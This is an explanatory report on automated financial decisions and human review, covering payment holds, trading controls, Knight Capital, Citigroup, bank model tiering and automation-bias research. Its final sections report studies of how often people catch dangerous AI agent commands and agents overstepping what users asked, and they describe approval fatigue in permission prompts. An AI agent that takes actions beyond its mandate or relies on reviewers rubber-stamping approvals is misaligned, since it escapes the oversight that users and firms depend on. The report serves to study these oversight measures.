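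Delaying a payment is worthwhile only if the bank uses the time to contact the customer. Suppose a £20,000 payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, and a phone call would persuade half of victims to stop. Holding the payment and calling the customer saves £1,000 on average. Holding it without calling saves nothing, and a customer making a legitimate payment may lose the house she was trying to buy.

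If the money is gone, UK banks usually have to refund the victim. Since 7 October 2024, the rules for consumers who lose money this way through Faster Payments or CHAPS have been:

- The bank must refund up to £85,000 per claim, minus an excess of up to £100 that it can't charge vulnerable customers.
- It has five business days, which it can extend to 35 if it needs more information.
- The customer must claim within 13 months of the last payment and must not have been grossly negligent.
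- The sending and receiving banks each pay half.

A victim who loses £5,000 gets back at least £4,900, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The original payment stays final and the fraudster may keep the money, so the rule reverses the customer's loss by moving it to the banks. This gives the receiving bank a reason to close fraudsters' accounts. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad or honest mistakes.

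The FCA and PSR, which regulate UK financial firms and payment systems, counted 126,000 claims between October 2024 and June 2025, around 15% fewer than in the same months a year earlier. The power to hold payments began in the same month as the refunds, so their effects can't be separated using this count, and other things may have changed too. The prospect of a refund may have led more victims to claim, in which case fraud itself fell by more than 15%. The PSR has commissioned an independent review, with a final report due by the third quarter of 2026.

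EU law has no such general right to a refund. The EU has provisionally agreed a Payment Services Regulation that would make banks refund customers deceived by someone pretending to be their bank, which is narrower protection than the UK's.

### From order to trade

Trading firms face similar problems but may have only milliseconds to act, while banks have seconds or days. Suppose a trader at a US broker wants to buy 10,000 shares at about $50 each, but types 10 million by mistake. The order is now worth $500 million instead of $500,000.

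The first protection is a pre-trade limit in the broker's own systems. The US markets regulator, the SEC, requires such limits under Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) summarises the rule. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to block duplicate orders, orders with an erroneous price or size, and orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital threshold. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

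The EU's equivalent for algorithmic trading, a technical standard called RTS 6, requires firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. Traders cannot override a block themselves. The firm can let a blocked order through only in exceptional circumstances, for that specific trade, after its risk staff have checked it and a designated person has approved it.

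If the limit is missing or too high, the broker's software will start buying. Suppose it has bought 2 million shares when someone notices. RTS 6 requires firms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange. Using it stops the broker from buying the other 8 million shares, but the broker still owns the first 2 million.

US stock exchanges limit how far a share's price can move. For most of the day, trades in a large company's shares must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, trading ends for the day.

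As a last resort, US exchanges can cancel completed trades if the price was "clearly erroneous", and a firm usually has to ask within 30 minutes. But exchanges now generally let a trade stand if it took place within the price band. Undoing a trade usually means making the opposite trade at whatever price the market offers. If the broker paid an average of $51.50 for its 2 million shares and the price falls back to $50, selling them will lose it $3 million.

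Computers apply the pre-trade limits and price bands automatically. People would be far too slow, and a mistaken stop does little harm because the trader can send the order again. Restarting often requires a person. Under RTS 6, an algorithm that has run more than a set number of times must shut down until a designated member of staff restarts it. People at the exchange also help decide whether to cancel completed trades, because cancelling can hurt someone who did nothing wrong. If an investor buys cheap shares from a mistaken seller and resells them, cancelling only the first trade leaves the investor owing shares that now cost more.

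### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a function it had stopped using in 2003.

The function, called Power Peg, split a customer's order into small ones and stopped when it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted the shares and didn't retest the rest. Power Peg stayed on the servers, no longer able to tell when an order was complete. The SEC describes what followed:

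| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new software that reuses the old switch for Power Peg. A technician misses one of eight servers, and nobody checks the work. |
| 1 August, 8:01 | An internal system starts sending e-mails that mention the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff receive 97 of them before the market opens and don't act. |
| 9:30 | The market opens. The eighth server starts sending orders and doesn't stop. |
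| Soon after | Senior staff see large positions building up but can't tell where they come from. |
| During the search for the cause | Staff remove the new software from the seven servers where it works. Those servers now start running Power Peg too. |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders. |

Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. This left it with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. Popper (2012) put the cost at about $10 million a minute.

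Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy, sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so a person watching it had to remember them. The supervisors had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and their attempt to repair this one made things worse.

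The market's protections helped others more than they helped Knight. CMS's *SEC* (2012) quotes Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, as saying that new circuit breakers had halted trading in some stocks and that clear rules had determined which trades exchanges could cancel. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had swung the most. Knight had to accept the rest and sell the resulting positions. Investors rescued it with $400 million a few days later, and it merged with another trading firm in 2013.

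Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but didn't ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC also notes that a second check of the installation could have found the missed server. Maker-checker would have worked well here, because comparing eight servers is easy and has a clear answer.

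### Citigroup's basket of shares

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of share index units instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so the order came to $444 billion.

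The trader then checked the total. Because a data feed was down, the software used a price of −1 for each unit, so the field that should have shown about $444 billion showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Bank of England, 65 came from hard limits. The trader dismissed all the others with one click. One of the dismissed warnings was for any basket over $100 million, but it couldn't display the basket's value because of the missing data. A final window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

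| Stage | Stopped | Still going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | | 349 orders, $444bn |
| Hard limits | 58 orders, $248bn | 291 orders, $196bn |
| Warnings the trader could dismiss | nothing | 291 orders, $196bn |
| Missing data and closed markets | 7 orders, $7bn | 284 orders, $189bn |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | 242 orders, $163bn | 42 orders, $24.6bn |
| Trader cancels at 09:10 | all unsold shares | $1.4bn already sold |

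Within five minutes, an index of European shares was just over 4% below its previous close. The people responsible for monitoring the orders were on leave, and the desk covering for them was asking other desks and reading the news to find out why the market had dropped. A second monitoring team's software filtered out all but eight of the 284 alerts about large orders. That team sent an e-mail at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the order. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. According to CMS's *FCA/PRA*, the FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the Bank of England's regulatory arm fined it £33,880,000.

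The hard limits applied to each order separately. An order could be worth up to $2 billion, so a basket of 349 orders could in principle reach almost $700 billion without breaking that limit. A limit on the basket's total value solves this problem. Citigroup's New York desk had one, in place since 2013 and set at $4 billion, but nobody had extended it to London. The FCA found that it would have stopped the whole basket.

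Citigroup added the $4 billion limit in London 11 days later and lowered the limit for a single order to $250 million. It also tightened a control that suspends trading in a share when its price moves too far. The bank had loosened that control's threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and never reviewed the change. The $4 billion limit is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell. A hard limit has to allow the largest legitimate order, so catching an error below the limit can still depend on someone reading a warning.

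### Why some errors were recoverable

Citigroup lost nothing on the $81 trillion entry, which it took 90 minutes to notice, but lost $48 million on the basket of shares, which it cancelled after 14 minutes. Speed of detection therefore can't explain the difference by itself. The bank could reverse the $81 trillion entry without anyone's consent because it was between two of the bank's own accounts and nobody outside had acted on it. The shares, like the Revlon money, had gone to other people who had a claim to keep them.

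Speed matters a great deal once an action has left the organisation, as Knight's losses of $10 million a minute suggest. But most of an action may still be inside the organisation after the first part has gone out. The software that handled Citigroup's basket was designed to spread the sales over the whole day to get a better price, and less than 1% of the $189 billion that reached it had gone to the market when the trader cancelled. Knight's software sent everything at once. When an organisation can't make an outside action reversible, it can often release the action slowly, which gives people a chance to find a mistake before most of the action has gone out.

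### Payments by AI agents

The existing rules depend heavily on whether a customer authorised a payment. UK banks must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, while the customer bears the loss from an authorised one unless another protection applies. If someone tells an AI agent to book a cheap flight to Rome and it buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week, the customer authorised the agent but probably not that ticket. The UK's fraud refunds won't help, because nobody committed fraud. If a fake website had deceived the agent, it is unclear whether the customer would count as a victim.

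The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that UK and EU payment firms must apply "strong customer authentication" when a user initiates an electronic payment, often a fingerprint plus a password or phone. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, argues that the requirement was meant for payments that people start and fits badly with agents that make many payments for one customer. The agent saves little effort if the customer has to approve each payment, but the check provides much less protection if the customer approves once and the agent pays freely afterwards.

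In March 2026 the FCA said it would consider whether payments by AI agents need new or different regulation, as Payment Expert (2026) reported. In July HM Treasury asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. BCLP's *UK Payment Services Regulation* (2026) gives 6 October as the closing date for replies. Neither step settles who pays when an agent makes a mistake and no fraud is involved.

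According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA gave firms more direct guidance on 24 November. It told them to work out how they will know they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It also told them to consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, and what liabilities they would take on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* adds that regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the AI.

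Card networks have moved faster, partly because they can extend existing protections. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists Visa's Agentic Ready programme, which started in March 2026 and included the UK and Europe in its first phase. In April, American Express became the first card network to offer protection for agents' purchases. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* reports that some online platforms have restricted AI agents, while others have let them buy and adjusted their fraud and chargeback practices.

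Another option is to give agents a more reversible way to pay. In September 2026 the payment company GoCardless and the food bank charity Trussell collected a donation through an AI agent, which GoCardless calls the UK's first live payment of its kind from a bank account. According to GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026), the donor chats with an agent, which sets up a Direct Debit, and the donor confirms it on a checkout page inside the chat. A Direct Debit lets the charity collect an agreed amount on an agreed schedule. The donor can cancel it at any time and is guaranteed a refund from the bank if a payment is taken in error.

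The payments are small, approved in advance and easy to reverse. GoCardless concludes that the test validated its belief that bank payments suit agents best, but it sells such payments. A donor confirming a regular gift to a food bank is also about the easiest case, so the test provides little evidence about agents that choose what to buy and pay without asking.

Few agents at financial firms have that much freedom yet. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 80% of 105 firms had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The article also reports that the FCA will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. US banks don't have to report near misses like Citigroup's, so nobody outside them knows how common such errors are. If firms report their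 agents' near misses, regulators will be able to estimate how often someone finds a wrong payment in time.

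## How banks tier models and lending decisions

A loan decision is harder to automate than a payment limit because the bank has to predict whether the borrower will repay, and it may take years to find out if it was right. Banks make these predictions with statistical models, and since 2011 US regulators have advised them to check the most important models most carefully. The original advice, SR 11-7, came from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026, both agencies and the FDIC, which insures deposits, replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

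### How a model gets its rating

Under SR 26-2, exposure and purpose determine a model's materiality, or how much it matters to the bank. Exposure is the weight of the model's output in the bank's decisions, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and the agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. Either exposure or purpose can make a model highly material.

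The bank then considers the model's inherent risk in light of its materiality. Inherent risk is higher if the model is complex, depends on many critical assumptions or uses poor data. In the earlier formula for human review, materiality corresponds roughly to the loss L and inherent risk to the chance of error p.

The result determines how much testing, validation and monitoring the model gets. Three invented models show how this might work:

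| Model | Exposure | Purpose | Inherent risk | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves credit cards in a $20 billion portfolio | high | lending | high: hundreds of inputs | extensive testing, full validation, frequent monitoring |
| Estimates recession losses on $300 million of loans | low | required by regulators | medium | thorough validation because of its purpose |
| Forecasts how much cash a branch needs | low | convenience | low | list it and watch its performance |

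SR 26-2 prescribes neither a number of tiers nor a treatment for each, so the last column is only one reasonable reading.

Developers test a model while they build it, for instance by checking how well it predicts defaults in years they left out of its data. Validators then examine whether the design makes sense and compare the model's predictions with what happened, usually before the bank first uses it. If the bank urgently needs the model before validation is complete, the agencies suggest limiting its use or watching it more closely until then. The bank keeps monitoring the model after validation, because a model built when interest rates were low may fail when they rise.

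The agencies also want "effective challenge" from people who know enough to find a model's faults, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get the faults fixed. SR 11-7 dealt at length with who validators should report to and how banks should pay them. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new version puts less emphasis on validators' independence and more on the rigour of the review. The shift is reasonable up to a point, since a separate department can also approve models with little scrutiny, but a validator whose bonus depends on launching the model has a reason not to look hard for faults.

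Banks should assess the risk of their models together as well as individually. Suppose a bank's models for credit cards, car loans and mortgages all use the same unemployment forecast. Each model may pass its own validation, but if the forecast is too optimistic, the bank will lend too freely in all three markets at once. Aircraft engineers worry about a shared power supply for the same reason, since one failure can disable several systems.

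### What SR 26-2 leaves out

SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The agencies state that they won't criticise a bank for not complying, although they can still act if poor model management breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from an earlier threshold of $1 billion, according to Orrick. It may still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

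The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that involve no statistical, economic or financial theory. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who went bankrupt in the past two years, that rule may fall outside the guidance, even though it leads to refusals just as a credit score can.

SR 26-2 tiers models rather than individual decisions, much as DO-178C assigns a level to a piece of software rather than to each landing. A mortgage model gets the same validation whether it assesses a $60,000 loan to a surgeon or a $900,000 loan to someone who has just changed jobs. The guidance does not determine which of these two loans a person should review.

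Reversibility isn't one of the named criteria either. Two models with the same exposure, purpose and inherent risk can get the same rating even if the bank can correct one model's mistakes the next day but can never correct the other's. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and their examples are financial loss, errors in financial statements and flawed management decisions. These are all harms to the bank, so an applicant's loss counts only if it also harms the bank, for example through a lawsuit.

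### The OCC's framework for generative and agentic AI

When the agencies published SR 26-2, the OCC (2026) announced that they would soon issue a joint request for information on banks' use of AI. Such a request asks for comments and imposes no rules. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* mentioned no later step than this plan. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has separately asked for comments on its examinations of banks' computer systems, in a document that mentions agentic AI.

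Meanwhile, examiners had begun asking banks where they used AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, according to CNA's unnamed sources. By October, examiners were also asking whether people remained involved in key decisions and how banks could shut down an AI agent, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these systems, announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the term US federal agencies now use for AI, following an executive order. The framework does name reversibility. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the factors that examiners may consider:

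- the consequence and reversibility of a decision or action
- its potential impact on customers, finances, compliance or operations
- the system's autonomy and permissions
- the sensitivity of the data
- whether anyone can explain or trace the output
- where the system comes from, including outside suppliers

An illustrative method uses factors like these to sort uses of AI into four tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that Tier 4, the lowest, is for tools that people fully control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) gives two of the OCC's lending examples, with real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2. The difference seems to be that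 an underwriter still decides in the second case.

How closely people should be involved depends on the consequences, autonomy and reversibility of the system's actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. The OCC's framework covers both prior approval and supervision, and the OCC warns against approval that amounts to clicking a button. Greenberg Traurig adds that reviewers may need the expertise, information, time and authority to stop an action, and that a high volume of approvals can undermine their work.

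Greenberg Traurig also expects examiners to look closely at systems that release fraud holds. A bank could let the system place holds by itself but require a person to lift them, because a wrong hold can be lifted later, whereas releasing an instant payment is final.

The framework also covers what a bank should do after its AI makes a mistake. According to Legal 500, the bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each, and have someone independent verify that it has put things right. These steps come much closer to reversing a decision "for everyone it affects" than restoring a database does.

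Still, the framework is no more binding than SR 26-2, and the OCC tells examiners not to expect banks to assess themselves against it. It also rates uses of AI rather than individual decisions, so a $500 loan and a $50,000 loan approved by the same system would presumably share a tier. And it applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, while SR 26-2 covers older kinds of models. As a result, when the same loan application is refused, the relevant guidance mentions reversibility if an AI agent made the decision but not if a conventional credit-scoring model did. This difference is odd because the framework's main principle is that controls should depend on the consequences, not the technology.

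### Britain, Canada and Singapore

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) principles for model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Canada's regulator, OSFI, published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover generative AI and agents.

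| | What determines the rating | Where people come in | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | exposure, purpose, inherent risk | experts challenge the model | not a named criterion |
| US, OCC framework | consequence, autonomy, data and other factors | prior approval or supervision, depending on the risk | named |
| UK, SS1/23 | materiality and complexity | the board and a named senior manager are responsible for managing model risk | not a tiering criterion |
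| Canada, E-23 | factors such as portfolio size, purpose, complexity, autonomy and effect on customers | more autonomy can raise the rating | not among the listed factors |
| Singapore, MAS proposal | impact, complexity and reliance on the AI | human oversight is one of the expected controls | not one of the three dimensions |

OSFI and MAS both consider how much a system does without human involvement and how it affects customers as well as the institution. A bank might consider reversibility when assessing those effects, since a permanent harm is worse than a brief one, but it could complete either assessment without asking whether anyone can undo the decision.

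### A loan application, step by step

None of these regulators tells a lender which applications a person should see, so lenders set their own rules. Suppose a lender earns $1,200 on a car loan of about $15,000 if the borrower repays, and loses $7,000 if the borrower defaults. The lender breaks even when the chance of default is 1,200 / 8,200, or about 14.6%.

The lender first checks an application against fixed rules, such as one on recent bankruptcies. A model then estimates the chance of default. The lender automatically approves the safest applicants and declines the riskiest, and it refers those in between to an underwriter, an employee who assesses loan applications.

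The underwriter spends $60 worth of time checking payslips and bank statements. Suppose this halves the estimated chance of default for half the applicants and raises it by half for the rest. The check is worth something only if it can change the decision:

| Model's estimate | Estimate after the check | Decision | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% or 6% | approve either way | $0 |
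| 16% | 8% or 24% | approve at 8%, decline at 24% | $272 |
| 40% | 20% or 60% | decline either way | $0 |

With these figures, a referral is worth its cost when the estimate is between about 11% and 26%.

Many lenders also refer every loan above a certain size. Tripling the loan, the profit and the loss widens the band only slightly, to between 10% and 28%, so the arithmetic gives only limited support for a size limit. A better argument is that the model's estimate may be badly wrong, perhaps because the applicant is a fraudster using a stolen identity with an excellent credit history.

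Lenders vary widely in how much they automate. Upstart, a US company that runs a lending platform, reported that it had fully automated 91% of its loans in the last quarter of 2024. That figure counts only loans that borrowers received, so it doesn't show how many refusals a person reviewed. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages for many first-time buyers, has a scorecard that either accepts an application or refers it to an underwriter. When the FHA tightened the scorecard in 2019, it expected to refer another 40,000 to 50,000 loans a year, or 4% to 5% of those it insured. It doesn't let lenders refuse anyone on the scorecard's result alone, so a person has to make every refusal.

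The evidence on referring cases to people is mixed. Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, studied 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank where loans below a certain threshold needed a risk manager's approval. He compared loans just above and just below the threshold and found that risk managers' involvement cut defaults by more than half. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a car lender that randomly assigned 140,000 applications to a machine or to human underwriters. The machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Its advantage was larger for complex loans, so the difficulty of a case doesn't by itself show that a person will handle it better. The studies' results may differ partly because Berg's risk managers were a second check on loans that bank staff wanted to make, while the car lender's underwriters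 replaced the machine.

Underwriters can also override the model. In a "low-side" override, they approve someone the model would decline, and in a "high-side" override, they decline someone it would approve. Suppose underwriters approve 100 applicants through low-side overrides. The model's average estimate of their default risk is 30%, but only 12 default. Either the underwriters used information that the model didn't include, or the model overestimates the risk for these applicants. The lender can't check high-side overrides this way because it never makes those loans.

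A high override rate may mean that the model is poor or that staff ignore it. Overrides can also let favouritism back into a process meant to be uniform. SR 11-7 discussed how to analyse overrides, but Orrick notes that the new guidance does not. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Lenders rarely publish their override rates.

### The duty to give reasons

US law gives refused applicants some protection whatever tier the model is in. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific main reasons or explains how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

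With a simple scorecard, a lender can work out why it rejected an applicant by comparing their points for each factor with the average for people who narrowly passed. If the applicant scored 40 points below that average on missed payments, 25 below on card debt and 2 below on time in their current job, the main reasons are missed payments and card debt.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, if a lender refuses an applicant on the score alone, the reasons in its notice must come from the score. If the application falls into the referral band (the "gray band") and an underwriter then refuses it, the reasons must come from both the score and the underwriter's assessment. Those reasons can be hard to give if the underwriter relied on a general impression or the model combines hundreds of inputs. Legal 500 reports that the OCC's tiering method involves checking whether someone can trace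 an output to reasons good enough for these notices.

The notice helps the applicant find mistakes that the lender can't see. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission reported that 5% of consumers had errors in a credit report that could lead them to pay more for products such as car loans. A lender can't tell that a missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, but the applicant will recognise the mistake. In the earlier formula, the notice raises d, the chance that someone finds the error.

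### Whether a refusal is reversible

To a lender, a refusal looks easy to reverse, because the lender has paid out nothing and can approve the same person tomorrow. An approval is harder to undo, since the borrower has spent the money and the lender generally can't demand early repayment from someone who pays on time. A lender that considers only its own losses will therefore put refusals in a lower tier than approvals and automate refusals more readily.

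| Wrong decision | Effect on the lender | Effect on the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses someone who would repay | loses $1,200 of profit and probably never finds out | may find another lender, or may lose the purchase |
| Approves someone who can't repay | loses $7,000 | gets the car, then debt and a default that can stay on record for seven years |

How reversible a refusal is for the applicant depends on what the loan was for. Someone refused credit for a new sofa can apply elsewhere next week, but someone who needs a car to start a job on Monday may lose the job, and a later approval won't bring it back. If a false record caused the refusal, the notice can take up to 30 days and the credit bureau usually has another 30 to investigate a dispute, by which time the seller has probably found another buyer. Refusals by the same model can therefore belong in different tiers for different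 applicants, and a lender that never asks about deadlines can't tell which is which. The FHA's ban on refusals by scorecard alone gives more weight to the effect on the applicant, as do the EU's GDPR, in Article 22, and the SCHUFA judgment.

A lender and an applicant may also disagree about what counts as an error. If a lender approved every applicant with a 30% chance of default, 70% would repay, but the lender would lose an average of $1,260 per loan. Refusing the whole group is therefore correct for the lender. Even if the 30% estimate is perfectly accurate, though, the lender refuses people who would have repaid, and no reviewer can reliably identify them without better information.

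The lender never sees whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, so it can't tell from its refusals if the 30% estimate is too high. It can find out by lending to a random sample of them. A trial with 200 applicants would cost about $252,000 if the estimate is right, and would measure the true default rate to within about six percentage points.

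## How well human review catches errors

Human review helps only if the reviewer notices when the machine is wrong. The earlier wire transfer example assumed that a good reviewer catches 70% of errors and a weak one 5%. In recent tests with AI agents, catch rates ranged from about 5% to about 60%, so the assumption for the weak reviewer is plausible.

### Taking over from a machine

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before AI agents existed. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the degrees within each experiment and calculated how closely people's performance followed the ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1.

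When automation worked, more of it was associated with better performance, with an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments. When it failed and people had to do the job by hand, those who had been using more automation did worse, with an average correlation of −0.34 across nine experiments.

Performance after a breakdown suffered most when the machine chose what to do instead of only analysing information. In the six experiments that compared these two arrangements, letting the machine choose had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation. This suggests that prior approval may be a weak check, because an agent that asks for approval has already chosen the action.

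The correlations reflect which differences were statistically significant, not how large they were, and most of the experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they consider essentially unpredictable. Taking over a broken system is also a different task from spotting a mistake in a proposal, so the meta-analysis doesn't show how often reviewers catch errors.

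### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. If a program recommends a refund for a working kettle and the manager agrees, the manager makes an error of commission. If the program doesn't flag that a customer has reported ten broken kettles this year and the manager doesn't notice either, the manager makes an error of omission.

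*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes one way to measure the bias, which is to let people decide alone, then show them wrong advice and count how often they abandon a correct answer.

Automation bias is stronger in some settings than in others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't find the bias tested experts on their normal kind of work. A count of studies is weak evidence of the size of an effect, but it gives some reason to expect a bank's payments staff to catch more errors than a customer supervising an agent on a phone.

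The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If a form takes one click to approve but requires a written reason to refuse, reviewers will therefore probably approve too often.

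The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In theory, people in a hurry should rely more on the machine. Some experiments have found this, but *Stuck on Suggestions* also cites research in which they relied on it less.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out from scratch. If a program recommends refusing a refund because the receipt is from 2019, the manager can look at the receipt, but if the explanation is that the customer's behaviour resembles fraud, the manager has nothing to check and may just find it convincing. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but it gives up much of the time the machine was supposed to save.

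### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually regarded as small. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise.

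This doesn't mean that adding a reviewer usually makes a machine worse, because in some experiments the person did better than the AI. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine will overturn correct decisions unless they know when to leave it alone. Some of the pilots who moved against their TCAS instructions may have made this mistake.

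Most of these experiments used AI systems that are now obsolete. If AI has since improved at many of the tasks and people haven't, more tasks will now be of the kind where combining people with AI lowered accuracy. But average accuracy counts all errors equally, so a reviewer who slightly lowers it can still be worth having if they catch the serious errors.

### Dangerous commands and overreaching agents

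Anthropic tested how well people review commands from its AI programming agent, Claude Code, which can ask for permission before running them on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

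The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check, so it had a commercial interest in them. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous, and people would probably catch fewer subtle ones.

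The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught only six. A company that used both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, assuming the testers behaved the same way. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands overall but only about 5% of those that got past the automatic check, and the second rate is the relevant one for an organisation that has a person review what an automatic filter lets through.

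People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven.

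Another group first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, 20 percentage points less than the first group (95% interval 8 to 32). People had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Seeing fewer prompts therefore doesn't necessarily make people more careful with each one, although other differences between the two designs could explain the result.

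Rare things are harder to spot, which is probably one reason for the gap between 60% and 13.6%. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were wrong, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching cluttered pictures for an object missed it 7% of the time when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Errors are even rarer in the wire transfer example, where one payment in a thousand is wrong.

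### What users approve in practice

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Alert fatigue is the same problem with warnings, and the Citigroup trader who dismissed hundreds of them with one click is an extreme case.

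A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which shows that people do read some requests. But a user may reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, so the 39% doesn't show how many dangerous plans users catch.

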